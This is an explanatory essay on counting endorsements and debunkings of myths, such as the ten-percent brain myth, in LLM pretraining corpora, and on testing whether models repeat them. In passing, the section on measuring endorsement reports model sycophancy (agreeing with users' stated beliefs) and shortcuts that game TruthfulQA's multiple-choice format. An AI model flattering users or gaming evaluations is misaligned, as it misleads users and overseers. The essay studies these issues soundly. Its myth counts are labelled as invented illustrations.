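For closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, a count from an open corpus is only a stand-in for the count in the model's own training data. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), by one of infini-gram's developers, describes open datasets as giving "some proxy" for the training data of the leading models.

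An example in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* shows that a phrase's frequency can depend on the choice of corpus. "University of Washington" occurs 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline, a filtered corpus of 16.7 terabytes, and 893,632 times in an unfiltered web crawl of 9.1 terabytes. Per terabyte, it is about twice as common in the filtered corpus. The crawl contains many languages and DCLM-baseline is mostly English, which may explain much of the difference. But if filtering can double how often a university's name appears, it could also affect how often a corpus mentions a myth.

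### A set of queries for one myth

All the numbers below for the ten-percent myth are invented, because there appear to be no published counts for it. But the queries would work in the real search engines.

| Queries | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "only use 10% of our brain", "use only 10% of our brain" | The usual wording, in either order |
| The same phrases with "10 percent", "10 per cent", "ten percent" or "ten per cent" | Numerals, words and British spelling |
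| The same phrases with "their brain", "your brain", "the brain" or "brains" | Other people's brains, and plurals |
| "the other 90% of your brain", "90% of the brain is unused" | Passages that take the myth for granted |
| "10%" or "ten percent" near "of our brain" or "brain capacity" | Looser rewordings |
| "solo usamos el 10% de nuestro cerebro" | The myth in Spanish |

Four ways of writing "only use" (with "only" or "just", before or after the verb), five ways of writing the quantity and six ways of referring to the brain give 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 phrases. Leaving out the subject helps, because "only use 10% of our brain" covers "we", "humans" and "most people" at once. It also avoids separate searches for "We only use" and "we only use", which infini-gram mini would treat as different phrases.

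Adding up the 120 counts can give too high a total, because some phrases contain others. Infini-gram mini matches characters, so a search for "10% of our brain" also counts every "10% of our brains". The original infini-gram matches whole tokens, so whether it does the same depends on how its tokenizer splits "brains". The safest approach is to collect the position of every hit and count each position once.

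A co-occurrence query matches passages where two phrases appear near each other, in either order. Infini-gram's default maximum distance is 100 tokens. A window that wide will include many unrelated passages, such as ones about a cancer that spreads to the brain in 10% of patients. A 20-token window would exclude some of them, but it would also miss passages that mention the number and the brain in different sentences.

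Co-occurrence counts can also be unreliable for common phrases. When a phrase in the query has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the count from a random sample of 50,000 documents that contain it. Suppose "10%" appears in 50 million documents and 5,000 of those also mention the brain nearby. The sample would contain only about five of the 5,000, and chance could easily make it two or nine. Infini-gram's developers warn that such a search can return zero, and give "birds AND oil" as an example. A researcher can raise the limit to 500,000 matches or use rarer phrases.

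Most corpora in the table exclude most non-English pages, so a low Spanish count there would be little evidence that the myth is rare in Spanish. For queries in other languages, the seven Common Crawl crawls from January to July 2025 in infini-gram mini are a better choice. An exact search can still miss mentions because of small differences in typing. For example, French writers usually put a space before the percent sign, and an exact search treats each of the several kinds of space as a different character.

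None of these queries shows whether a passage endorses the myth, since a debunking can contain the myth word for word. If "we only use 10% of our brains" occurs 1,000 times and 300 of those are part of the longer phrase "myth that we only use 10% of our brains", we could subtract the 300. But the remaining 700 would still include passages such as "People say that we only use 10% of our brains. They are wrong." Separating these from endorsements requires reading the surrounding text and labeling each passage's stance.

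### How many of the hits are real

Precision is the share of hits that mention the myth, whatever their stance. A researcher can estimate it by reading a random sample of hits. If 170 of 200 sampled hits mention the myth, the estimated precision is 85%. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 80% and 90%.

The sample must be random because a suffix array sorts hits by the words that follow the phrase. The first 200 hits would continue in similar ways, and many might be copies of the same page.

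Precision can also differ between corpora. Elazar and colleagues searched for email addresses with the same method in each corpus and checked 100 random hits by hand. Precision was 99% in C4 but 43% in the Pile. A researcher who compares counts of a myth across corpora should therefore check a sample from each.

Recall is the share of all real mentions that the queries found. It is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of the mentions. One method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, compares two separate searches. Suppose the exact phrases find 6,000 real mentions, the co-occurrence queries find 5,000, and 3,000 mentions are in both sets. The co-occurrence queries found half of the mentions in the first set. If they also found half of all real mentions, the total is 10,000. Together, the two searches found 8,000 distinct mentions, so their combined recall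 is 80%.

This is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the searches miss different passages at random, but both will miss a passage that expresses the myth in an unusual way, such as "most of your grey matter never wakes up". Reading a random sample of pages about the brain would help show which mentions the queries missed.

Newer search engines may help find unusual wordings of a myth. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes one that represents words as lists of numbers, so that words with similar meanings can match. Its developers tested it on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. It should find more paraphrases, but probably also more unrelated passages.

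Recall matters most when it differs between endorsements and debunkings. People who believe the myth may tend to repeat it in its usual form, while a debunker might write "no part of your brain is idle, whatever you have heard". Suppose there are 1,000 endorsements and 1,000 debunkings, so that *S* is zero, and the queries find 80% of the endorsements but only half of the debunkings. The measured balance would be (800 − 500) / 1,300, or about 0.23. If recall were equally low for both, the total count would be too low but the balance would still be correct.

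### Copies and repetitions

Web corpora contain many copies of the same text. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile had at least one exact duplicate, partly because its creators deliberately included some sources more than once. Keeping one copy of each document would reduce the Pile from 211 million documents to about 136 million. About half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates.

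A study should report the number of mentions both with and without duplicate articles and check whether the result depends on the choice. The raw count is a better measure of what the model was trained on, because five copies of an article in the training data are processed five times. But five copies of one article probably affect the model less than five articles by different people, which use different wordings and contexts.

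Removing exact copies still leaves near-copies. C4 contains no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found large groups of nearly identical pages in it, which websites had generated from templates. A news agency's story about the brain might also appear on 50 sites with different menus and advertisements. To find such copies, a researcher has to compare the passages around the myth instead of the whole pages.

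Repetition within a document is a separate problem. Infini-gram counts occurrences, so an article that mentions the myth four times adds four to the count. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes a searchable collection of 1.36 billion news articles that counts repeated terms the same way.

Repeated mentions within a document may inflate the count of debunkings more than that of endorsements, because a fact-check often repeats the myth in its headline, summary and verdict, whereas a believer may mention it once in passing. Suppose 100 documents endorse the myth once each and 50 documents debunk it but mention it four times each. Counting documents gives a balance of (100 − 50) / 150, or about +0.33, which seems to favour the myth. Counting occurrences gives (100 − 200) / 300, or about −0.33, which seems to favour the refutation. A reasonable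 compromise is to treat nearby occurrences as one passage and give it a single stance label.

### Test questions in the corpus

A corpus may also contain the questions that researchers later use to test the model. If a page lists TruthfulQA questions with their correct answers, the model may learn those answers without learning much about the myths. The page also adds a mention to the count for every myth on it.

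Xu and colleagues searched several corpora for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared somewhere in the corpus. By this measure, 13.2% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, were dirty in the Pile and 27.7% in DCLM-baseline. For ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the shares were 1.4% in the Pile and 32.6% in DCLM-baseline. Across all benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty entries in DCLM-baseline appeared together with the exact correct answer.

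TruthfulQA was not among the 24 benchmarks. The Pile dates from 2020 and TruthfulQA from 2021, so the Pile can't contain copies of the published benchmark, although it may contain the older web pages that some questions were based on. DCLM-baseline includes pages from as late as 2022, so anyone who uses it should first search it for the questions. An ordinary web page can match a short question by chance, so a page with a dozen TruthfulQA questions is a much more reliable sign of a leak than a page with one short match.

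### Counting by website

A researcher can count pages from websites known to spread a claim instead of searching for the claim itself. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, did this for Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the text in open corpora. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* mainly concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The archive contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

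This method avoids most wording problems, since it finds a page however the author phrases the claim. It also makes stance easier to judge if nearly all of a website's pages take the same side. However, developers filter Common Crawl before training, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. The 40,000 pages are also a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages with each crawl. DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models' answers, but the count alone can't show that they will.

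DFRLab tried to check whether some other archived pages had been used to train Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and seeing whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another Russian propaganda site, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

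DFRLab takes this as evidence that pages in the archive don't always end up in a model's training data. The result could also arise if the archive held many copies of the RT article but few of any single Reliable Russian News page, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. A total for a whole website can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also couldn't run the test on the Pravda pages, because most of them appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data end.

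The number of archived pages can overstate how much article text was archived. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had indexed many sites belonging to Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media content. The archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text, because the sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

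A model that continues the RT article word for word might still contradict its claims when someone asks about them. To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, researchers have to train a model on it, as Waight and colleagues did with state media.

Counting by website works less well for popular myths, which don't come from a particular group of sites. It would miss a claim that had spread from its original source to blogs and forums. A health magazine might also repeat the ten-percent myth in one article and refute it in another, and counting its pages would not distinguish the two.

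## Sorting mentions into endorsing and debunking

### Four labels and six hard passages

A researcher needs to label each passage that a search finds as endorsing, debunking, neutral, or unclear if a careful reader can't work out its stance.

Many real passages don't fit these labels neatly. The table applies them to six invented examples.

| Passage | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The headline "You only use 10% of your brain", above an article that explains why this is wrong | Debunking | The article rejects the headline |
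| "Many people believe that we only use 10% of our brains." | Neutral | The sentence reports a belief; the label changes if the next sentence takes a side |
| "We only use 10% of our brains, and my brother is saving his for a special occasion." | Unclear | The joke works whether or not the writer believes the myth |
| In a novel, a professor tells his class that they use a tenth of their brains | Neutral | The label changes if the plot proves him right or another character corrects him |
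| A forum thread whose first post endorses the myth and whose replies refute it | One label per post | No single label fits the thread |
| "Our course unlocks the other 90% of your brain." | Endorsing | The offer makes sense only if the myth is true |

The last example never states the myth, but a reader who trusts the advert will come away believing it. The Text Retrieval Conference, which evaluates search engines, used a test that handles such cases (TREC, 2021). Its assessors read web pages about treatments and labelled a page supportive if it would support a decision to use the treatment. They did not judge whether the page was correct, and they scored its credibility separately. The same rule makes sense for myths, since a blog post can endorse a myth even if it is badly written.

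"Many people believe" is also hard to label, because writers often use it to lead up to a correction. Annotators who know the myth is false may choose "debunking" before any correction appears, and they may do the same with questions. *A Stance Data Set on Polarized Conversations on Twitter* (2020), which covers the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, treats questions, flat statements and bare headlines as neutral. It also labels tweets neutral if they contain the search terms but have no clear relation to the claim. When counting mentions of a myth, it is better to discard those tweets, because they don't mention it.

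Mentions that appear in fiction deserve a separate mark, in addition to their label as endorsing or debunking. A news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, describes models that adopted false claims even from training documents presented as fictitious.

*S* excludes unclear passages, as it does neutral ones, but their number shows how far *S* could be wrong. If a myth has 400 endorsing, 600 debunking and 100 unclear passages, *S* is −0.20. It would be −0.09 if all the unclear passages endorsed the myth and −0.27 if they all debunked it.

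### Sentence, window or document

The labels depend on how much text the annotator reads. A sentence is quick to label, but a headline that restates the myth looks like an endorsement when read alone. A window, such as the 100 words on either side of the mention, usually includes the correction. A whole document gives the most context, but it may contain several stances or be as long as a book.

The following three documents are invented examples. A short fact-check states the myth in its headline, says that many people believe it, and then rejects it. A forum thread has one post endorsing the myth and two replies that restate and refute it. A self-help page takes the myth for granted twice in one paragraph. Overlapping windows within one post or article count once.

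| Unit | *E* | *D* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 4 | 3 | +0.14 |
| Window | 2 | 3 | −0.20 |
| Document | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |

The same text can therefore count as endorsing or debunking the myth, depending on the unit. Windows are probably the best default, because they catch most corrections without forcing one label on a long thread. A researcher should still label a few hundred mentions in all three ways to see how much the choice matters.

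Labeling a whole window doesn't record whether the refutation comes before or after the misconception, and this order could affect a model. A model predicts text from left to right, so a refutation can't influence its prediction of a headline above it. "It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains" puts the warning first, whereas "We only use 10% of our brains? Wrong" puts it last. Annotators can record the order with little extra work, and researchers can later test whether it matters.

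The annotator should also read the text as it appears in the corpus. TREC let its assessors open the live web page when they were unsure about the plain text, which is sensible for a study of search but not of training data. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker report in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* that the cleaned version of C4 often lacks section headers and other important material. If a page lists myths without correcting them under the heading "Things people get wrong about the brain", and cleaning removes the heading, the model trains on what looks like a list of facts.

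Forum threads can lose their context too. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced the corpus of that name, reports that small models did better when each Reddit post and reply was a separate document than when the researchers joined them into threads. If a corpus stores Reddit this way, a first post that endorses a myth is separated from the replies that refute it. A search for the myth will find the post but miss a reply that says only "That's nonsense", so the refutation is left out of the count.

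### Annotators and agreement

Labeling starts with a written guide that defines each label and uses examples to show how to label hard cases. Two people then label the same passages independently. They will disagree at first, often because the guide doesn't cover something. For *The COVMis-Stance dataset* (2022), a collection of tweets about COVID-19 misinformation, the researchers measured agreement after every 12 false claims, discussed the disagreements and improved the guide. Anyone who revises the guide this way should also recheck the labels assigned before each change.

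The same researchers drew part of their sample from tweets that linked to fact-checks, to make sure they had enough tweets opposing the misinformation. Such a sample is good for training annotators and classifiers. Estimating what share of passages in a corpus debunk a myth requires a random sample, because here the researchers chose how many opposing tweets to include.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

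*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of passages. If each labels half of them endorsing and half debunking, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. But if each labels 80% of them debunking, chance would produce 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% agreement, and kappa is only 0.38. A low kappa for a heavily debunked myth may therefore reflect the uneven split of labels more than careless work, so a study should also report the raw agreement.

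Kappa in its basic form also treats all disagreements alike, although they affect *S* differently. With 40 endorsing and 60 debunking passages, moving one passage from debunking to neutral raises *S* by about 0.008, while moving it to endorsing raises *S* by 0.02. The most informative way to report agreement is a table of how often each pair of labels occurred.

Once the annotators agree well enough, a model can label the remaining passages. The researcher tests it on hand-labelled passages from the same corpus, excluding any used to train the model or design its prompt. Accuracy on another kind of text is a poor guide, because a classifier that labels tweets well may do badly on textbooks or adverts.

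Some web pages about health myths are already labelled. *HealthContradict* (2025) pairs pages from the TREC collections that contradict each other about a treatment, including pages from an uncleaned version of C4. Labelling is slow, however. In 2021 the assessors finished only 35 of the 50 topics, and Clarke and colleagues suspect this was partly because web pages are hard to read as plain text.

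### How well classifiers sort Reddit comments

The closest test of automatic labelling comes from Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*. They collected 65,173 Reddit comments about three claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false:

- One billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California.
- Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach to cure COVID-19.
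- Tattoos on the knuckles of Kilmar Ábrego García, a Salvadoran man, prove that he belonged to the gang MS-13.

GPT-4o suggested comments, and a human annotator reviewed them until 900 had been confirmed. For each claim, 100 comments spread it ("belief"), 100 corrected it ("fact-check") and 100 did neither ("other"). Two annotators judged every comment without seeing the rest of its thread. They agreed on 83.4% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.752. Lee and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but on the scale in *VaccineLies* (2022), a collection of tweets about vaccine misinformation, a kappa from 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate.

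The researchers compared fine-tuned classifiers, which learn from labelled comments, with zero-shot classifiers, which receive only the names or descriptions of the labels. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the precision *P* and recall *R* for each label as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect classifier scores 1. All the zero-shot models in the table used the same three generic labels, such as "spreads misinformation".

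| Classifier | Belief | Fact-check | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5, zero-shot | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-70B, zero-shot | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, zero-shot | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

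RoBERTa and DistilBERT are small, older models, but they beat much larger ones after training on a few hundred comments. The gap is widest in identifying comments that express belief. If a classifier misses endorsements more often than refutations, a count of myths based on it will make the corpus look more sceptical than it is.

Fine-tuning had a smaller advantage when the labels described the kinds of comment found under each claim, such as "outrage" for the water story. With these labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.57 across the three claims, close to RoBERTa's 0.62. Lee and colleagues wrote the labels after inspecting the annotated comments, which may have inflated Claude's score. They did not test flagship models or include labelled examples in the prompts.

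Giving the model examples might help. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 0.89 on Reddit posts about cancer for GPT-4o with one example and Gemini 3.0 Flash with five. But those models only had to detect misinformation, which may be easier than deciding whether a comment endorses or debunks a particular claim.

The two annotators seldom confused belief with fact-checking, and when they did, the comment was usually sarcastic or ironic. Lee and colleagues think sarcasm also helps explain why the classifiers missed belief, although they give no separate error rate for sarcastic comments. A comment such as "Sure, and the other 90% of your brain is packing foam" debunks the ten-percent myth but is worded as if the writer believes it.

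Some of the errors may come from the label definitions. For the bleach claim, ridicule and political humour could count as belief, but humour and satire are also listed as typical features of "other". A labelling guide for popular myths would need a clearer rule about jokes.

The choice of classifier for common myths could depend on cost. Lee and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3.11 per 1,000 comments. At that price, labeling the 300,000 mentions of the invented myth C would cost about $930, and windows longer than a Reddit comment would cost more. RoBERTa took 0.007 seconds per comment, so it could label all 300,000 in about 35 minutes.

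### Correcting for classifier error

If a researcher knows how often a classifier errs, simple algebra can remove much of the distortion. Take only the passages that endorse or debunk the myth, and let *π* be the share that truly endorse it. The classifier's sensitivity, *a*, is the share of endorsing passages that it labels correctly. Its specificity, *b*, is the share of debunking passages that it labels correctly. The observed endorsing share is then

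*p* = *aπ* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *π*),

because the passages labelled endorsing include both real endorsements and mislabelled debunkings. Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the classifier labels 40% of the passages as endorsing, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, the corrected share *π* is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) ≈ 0.31. The stance balance, *S* = 2*π* − 1, then moves from −0.20 to about −0.38. Among 1,000 such passages, about 308 endorse the myth and 692 debunk it. The classifier correctly labels about 262 of the endorsements and mislabels about 138 of the debunkings as endorsing, for a total of 400.

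The correction can also be tiny. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, it raised the estimated share of flawed add-ons from 26.1% to 26.5%, because missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

The error rates are estimates, and their uncertainty adds to that of the corrected share. If the researcher measured them on 100 endorsing and 100 debunking passages, the 95% interval for *S* in the example would run from about −0.56 to −0.20. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) obtains such intervals by simulation, drawing new error rates and a new sample 10,000 times and applying the formula each time.

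The formula can give a negative share when nearly all mentions of a myth fall on one side. Only 3.3% of the mentions of myth C endorse it, but this classifier would report about 22%, nearly all of them mislabelled debunkings. If the researcher then estimated the specificity at 0.76 instead of the true 0.80, the corrected share would be −3%. The estimate turns negative whenever the observed share is below the false-positive rate, 1 − *b* (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024). *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for pregnant women in police crash reports, avoided the problem by applying the correction only to reports that an initial screen had flagged, 78% of which were real cases.

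The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the counts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a model that checks the work of AI agents, had sensitivity only for patterns of error, not for the single turns of conversation its correction required, so that correction was only a rough illustration. Sensitivity measured on whole documents would be just as unsuitable for correcting a count of windows.

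A classifier may label some neutral passages as endorsing or debunking, which complicates the calculation. The researcher then needs a table of how often passages with each true label receive each assigned label, and has to solve one equation per label instead of a single equation. This is worth doing because about 78% of the disagreements between Lee and colleagues' annotators involved the label "other".

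### Why each myth needs its own check

Putting *S* into the formula for the observed share gives a simple result:

observed *S* = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true *S* + (*a* − *b*).

If *a* and *b* are the same for every myth, classifier error scales down every balance by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount. With the rates above, myth A's balance would fall from 0.80 to 0.57 and myth C's would rise from −0.93 to −0.56. The order of the myths wouldn't change, nor would the correlation between *S* and a model's endorsement. The corrected values would matter only for predicting how often the model endorses each myth.

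Classifier errors are a much bigger problem when their rates differ between myths. Suppose two myths have the same true balance of −0.38, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 for both. If its specificity is 0.95 for one myth and 0.65 for the other, perhaps because people often debunk the second one sarcastically, the observed balances will be −0.41 and +0.01. Differences like this could hide a real relation between *S* and endorsement or create a false one.

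The accuracy of a stance classifier could plausibly differ widely between misconceptions. In the Reddit study, RoBERTa's average F1 score ranged from 0.56 for the tattoo claim to 0.69 for the water claim. The precision of the stance classifier in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* also varied between policy issues.

Checking each myth separately takes so much labelling that the classifier may be unnecessary. In the earlier example, 200 hand-labelled passages gave a corrected *S* with a margin of about ±0.18. If the researcher instead drew 200 endorsing or debunking passages at random and counted the labels, the margin would be about ±0.13. Multiplying the shares by the total number of such passages would also give *E* and *D*. A classifier is more useful for comparing many websites or corpora, or for a group of myths shown to have similar error rates.

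### Whether one debunking cancels one endorsement

The definition of *S* gives an endorsement and a debunking equal weight, and there is no strong reason to think that they affect a model equally. A debunking may count for less because it repeats the myth. It may count for more if it explains the truth at length. A more general balance gives each debunking a weight *w*:

*S*(*w*) = (*E* − *wD*) / (*E* + *wD*).

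For a myth with 40 endorsements and 60 debunkings, *S*(*w*) is +0.14 when *w* is 0.5, −0.20 when *w* is 1 and −0.50 when *w* is 2. The choice of *w* therefore determines whether we should expect the model to favour the myth. The best way to estimate *w* is through training experiments that vary the text, such as those in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. Choosing the value that best fits the models' answers would make *S*(*w*) seem to predict those answers better than it does, especially with only 50 myths.

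The choice of *w* does not affect how myths rank, however, as long as *w* is positive and the same for all of them, because *S*(*w*) always rises with the ratio *E*/*D*. The order can change only if some debunkings count for more than others. A debunking that gives the correct answer might deserve more weight than one that only calls the claim a myth, so annotators should record which debunkings give the correct answer.

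## Measuring whether a model endorses a myth

To find out whether the number of passages endorsing or debunking a myth predicts whether a model repeats it, a researcher also has to measure how far the model endorses the myth. Different tests can give opposite results. For example, a model might say it is false that people use only 10% of their brains, then offer advice on unlocking the other 90%.

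The table applies four kinds of test to that myth.

| Test | Example prompt | Sign of endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Two completions | "How much of the brain do people use? They use" | "ten percent of it" is more probable than a true completion |
| Stated claim | "True or false: we only use 10% of our brains." | The model answers "True" |
| Open question | "How much of the brain do people use?" | The answer asserts that people use about a tenth |
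| Presupposing question | "How can I start using the other 90% of my brain?" | The model gives advice and doesn't correct the premise |

### Comparing two completions

A researcher can measure endorsement by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a false and a true completion of the same opening words, without having the model generate any text. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the preceding text.

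This test suits base models, which don't reliably answer questions. It also produces a graded score, *F*/(*F* + *T*), where *F* is the probability of the false completion and *T* is the probability of the true one. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it distinguishes a myth that is slightly less probable than the truth from one that is much less probable.

The length of the completions can distort the score. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so long completions tend to lose. A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. In this invented example, it reverses the result:

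| Completion | Tokens | Probability | Log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ten percent of it" | 4 | 0.010 | −4.61 | −1.15 |
| "all of it, though not all at once" | 9 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −0.77 |

Without normalisation, the false completion is ten times as probable as the true one, and the model's endorsement of the myth is 91%. With normalisation, the true completion scores higher. The per-token figures convert to probabilities of 0.32 for the false completion and 0.46 for the true one, which gives an endorsement of 41%.

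Neither figure is reliable. The first penalises the true completion for its length, and the second rewards it for words such as "once", which is easy to predict after "not all at" but has nothing to do with how much of the brain people use. Comparing completions of equal length is safer. For example, the researcher can compare "fact" with "myth" after "The idea that we only use 10% of our brains is a". But fact-checkers often use the phrase "the idea that", so it may make "myth" more likely. Averaging over several openings reduces this problem, though the model may still split its probability among several false answers.

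The original multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA used this kind of test, calculating the log-probability of each answer separately and taking the highest as the model's choice. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, it later became common to show the model all the answers at once and ask it to pick one. A model can do well in this format by choosing the odd one out, because only one answer can be correct and many of the false answers to a question are paraphrases of one another.

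TurnTrout (*Gaming TruthfulQA*, 2025) calculated that a few simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. An implementation scored 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

The benchmark's developers responded with the two-answer version, but they doubt that models relied much on the shortcut, because nearly all of them scored higher with two answers than with more. This is weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50% with two answers and only about 20% with five or six.

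The two-answer version also has shortcuts, because the wording of an answer can hint at whether it is true. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier that used features of the wording such as negations, the amount of hedging and the word count. Tests of myths are especially prone to this problem because the true answer is so often a denial. A model that prefers answers beginning with "No" would look well informed. The control questions about widely denied truths would reveal this preference, since their correct answer is "Yes".

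### Asking whether a claim is true

The most direct way to measure endorsement is to show a model the myth and ask whether it is true. Koopman and Zuccon did this with the 50 psychology myths from Lilienfeld's book, instructing four models to answer "True" or "False" and then explain. When the prompt contained only the myth, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 endorsed 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed 22%, and GPT-4o endorsed 24%.

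For comparison, junior psychology students in an earlier study endorsed 63% of myths, and seniors endorsed 51%. Another study of 829 people found that they believed 43% of myths, so the size of the gap between models and people depends on which people the models are compared with.

Koopman and Zuccon also put "I'm very sceptical of" or "I truly believe" in front of each myth. In general, the models endorsed the fewest myths after the sceptical opening and the most after the believing one. This could be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that even a tentative suggestion can trigger it. They asked five assistants open questions, adding an answer that the user believed but was really not sure about. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

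The prompts in the myth study are also ambiguous. If someone writes "I truly believe we only use 10% of our brains" and asks whether the statement is true, the answer "True" could mean only that the person believes it. The neutral prompt avoids both problems, so it is the best of the three for comparing endorsement with the myth's frequency in pretraining data.

Its results are hard to use for that purpose, however, because 8% of 50 myths is only four. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten positive cases for each predictor in a regression, and a study of this question needs at least two predictors, *E* and *D*. Even GPT-4o's 12 endorsed myths are barely enough for one predictor.

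With so few cases, a handful of questionable items could also determine the result. The list includes "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" and "Criminal profiling helps solve cases", which a well-informed person might accept as worded. If two of a model's four endorsements were of statements like these, half of its apparent belief in myths would come from the list's wording.

Graded scores provide more information than yes-or-no scores from the same 50 myths. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.30 for one myth and 0.001 for another, a yes-or-no score records both as rejected. A graded score keeps the difference, so researchers can test whether the myths' counts in the pretraining data predict it.

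Testing base models should also help, because they are likely to endorse more myths than chat models and so would give a regression more positive cases. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* notes that base models do substantially worse on the benchmark than chat models with similar scores on general tests. In the GPT-3 generation, larger base models also did worse than smaller ones, but this is no longer true.

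### Scores that swing during pretraining

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* uses graded scores to test base models on surprising truths and common misconceptions. It covers many checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two models with public training data. For the misconceptions, each prompt began with 100 obvious claims, such as that the heart pumps blood, each followed by its correct answer. The prompt ended with a claim such as "Frogs are reptiles", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False".

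The obvious claims show the model the format but not whether to judge claims by what is true or by what sounds true, because both rules give the same answer for all of them. The rules give different answers only for the 277 misconceptions and the 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper.

Results on this test swung between checkpoints, while results on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable. The same study included an arithmetic test in which a model could either do the sum or continue a pattern in the earlier answers. On that test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

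These swings also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so they aren't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. They don't seem to be momentary noise either, because one more training step hardly changed the model's behaviour. The researchers suspect that the text in each stretch of training partly determines which habit the model shows. They found some support for this when they trained an intermediate checkpoint further on selected text, which steadied its behaviour on the arithmetic test in whichever direction they had chosen.

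If the same is true of myths, a count over the whole corpus would miss the effect of the model's most recent training data. A single checkpoint could also be misleading. The ranking of myths would stay the same if the model's endorsement of all of them rose and fell together, but in this study, results on different datasets often didn't move together, even within one type of test. Measuring endorsement at several neighbouring checkpoints and averaging the scores would be safer.

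### Open questions and free continuations

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two completions, so an open question is closer to ordinary use. It also lets the model give an answer the researcher didn't foresee. But someone has to judge whether the answer endorses the myth, which raises the same problems as labelling passages in a corpus. An answer can mention the myth without asserting it, or avoid the subject.

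Levy, Saxon and Wang (2021), in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation*, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. They chose 17 well-known conspiracy theory topics and gave the model a neutral opening for each, such as "The Earth is" for the flat-Earth theory. The model continued each opening 20 times, producing 340 continuations.

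Seven paid workers compared each continuation with a description of the known theories, and the researchers checked those that a clear majority had marked as affirming a theory. "The Earth is flat" counted as affirming a theory, but a continuation that called the flat Earth a conspiracy theory did not. The largest of the three versions they tested, with 762 million parameters, affirmed a theory in nearly 10% of its continuations. The middle version did so about half as often, and the smallest in just over 1%.

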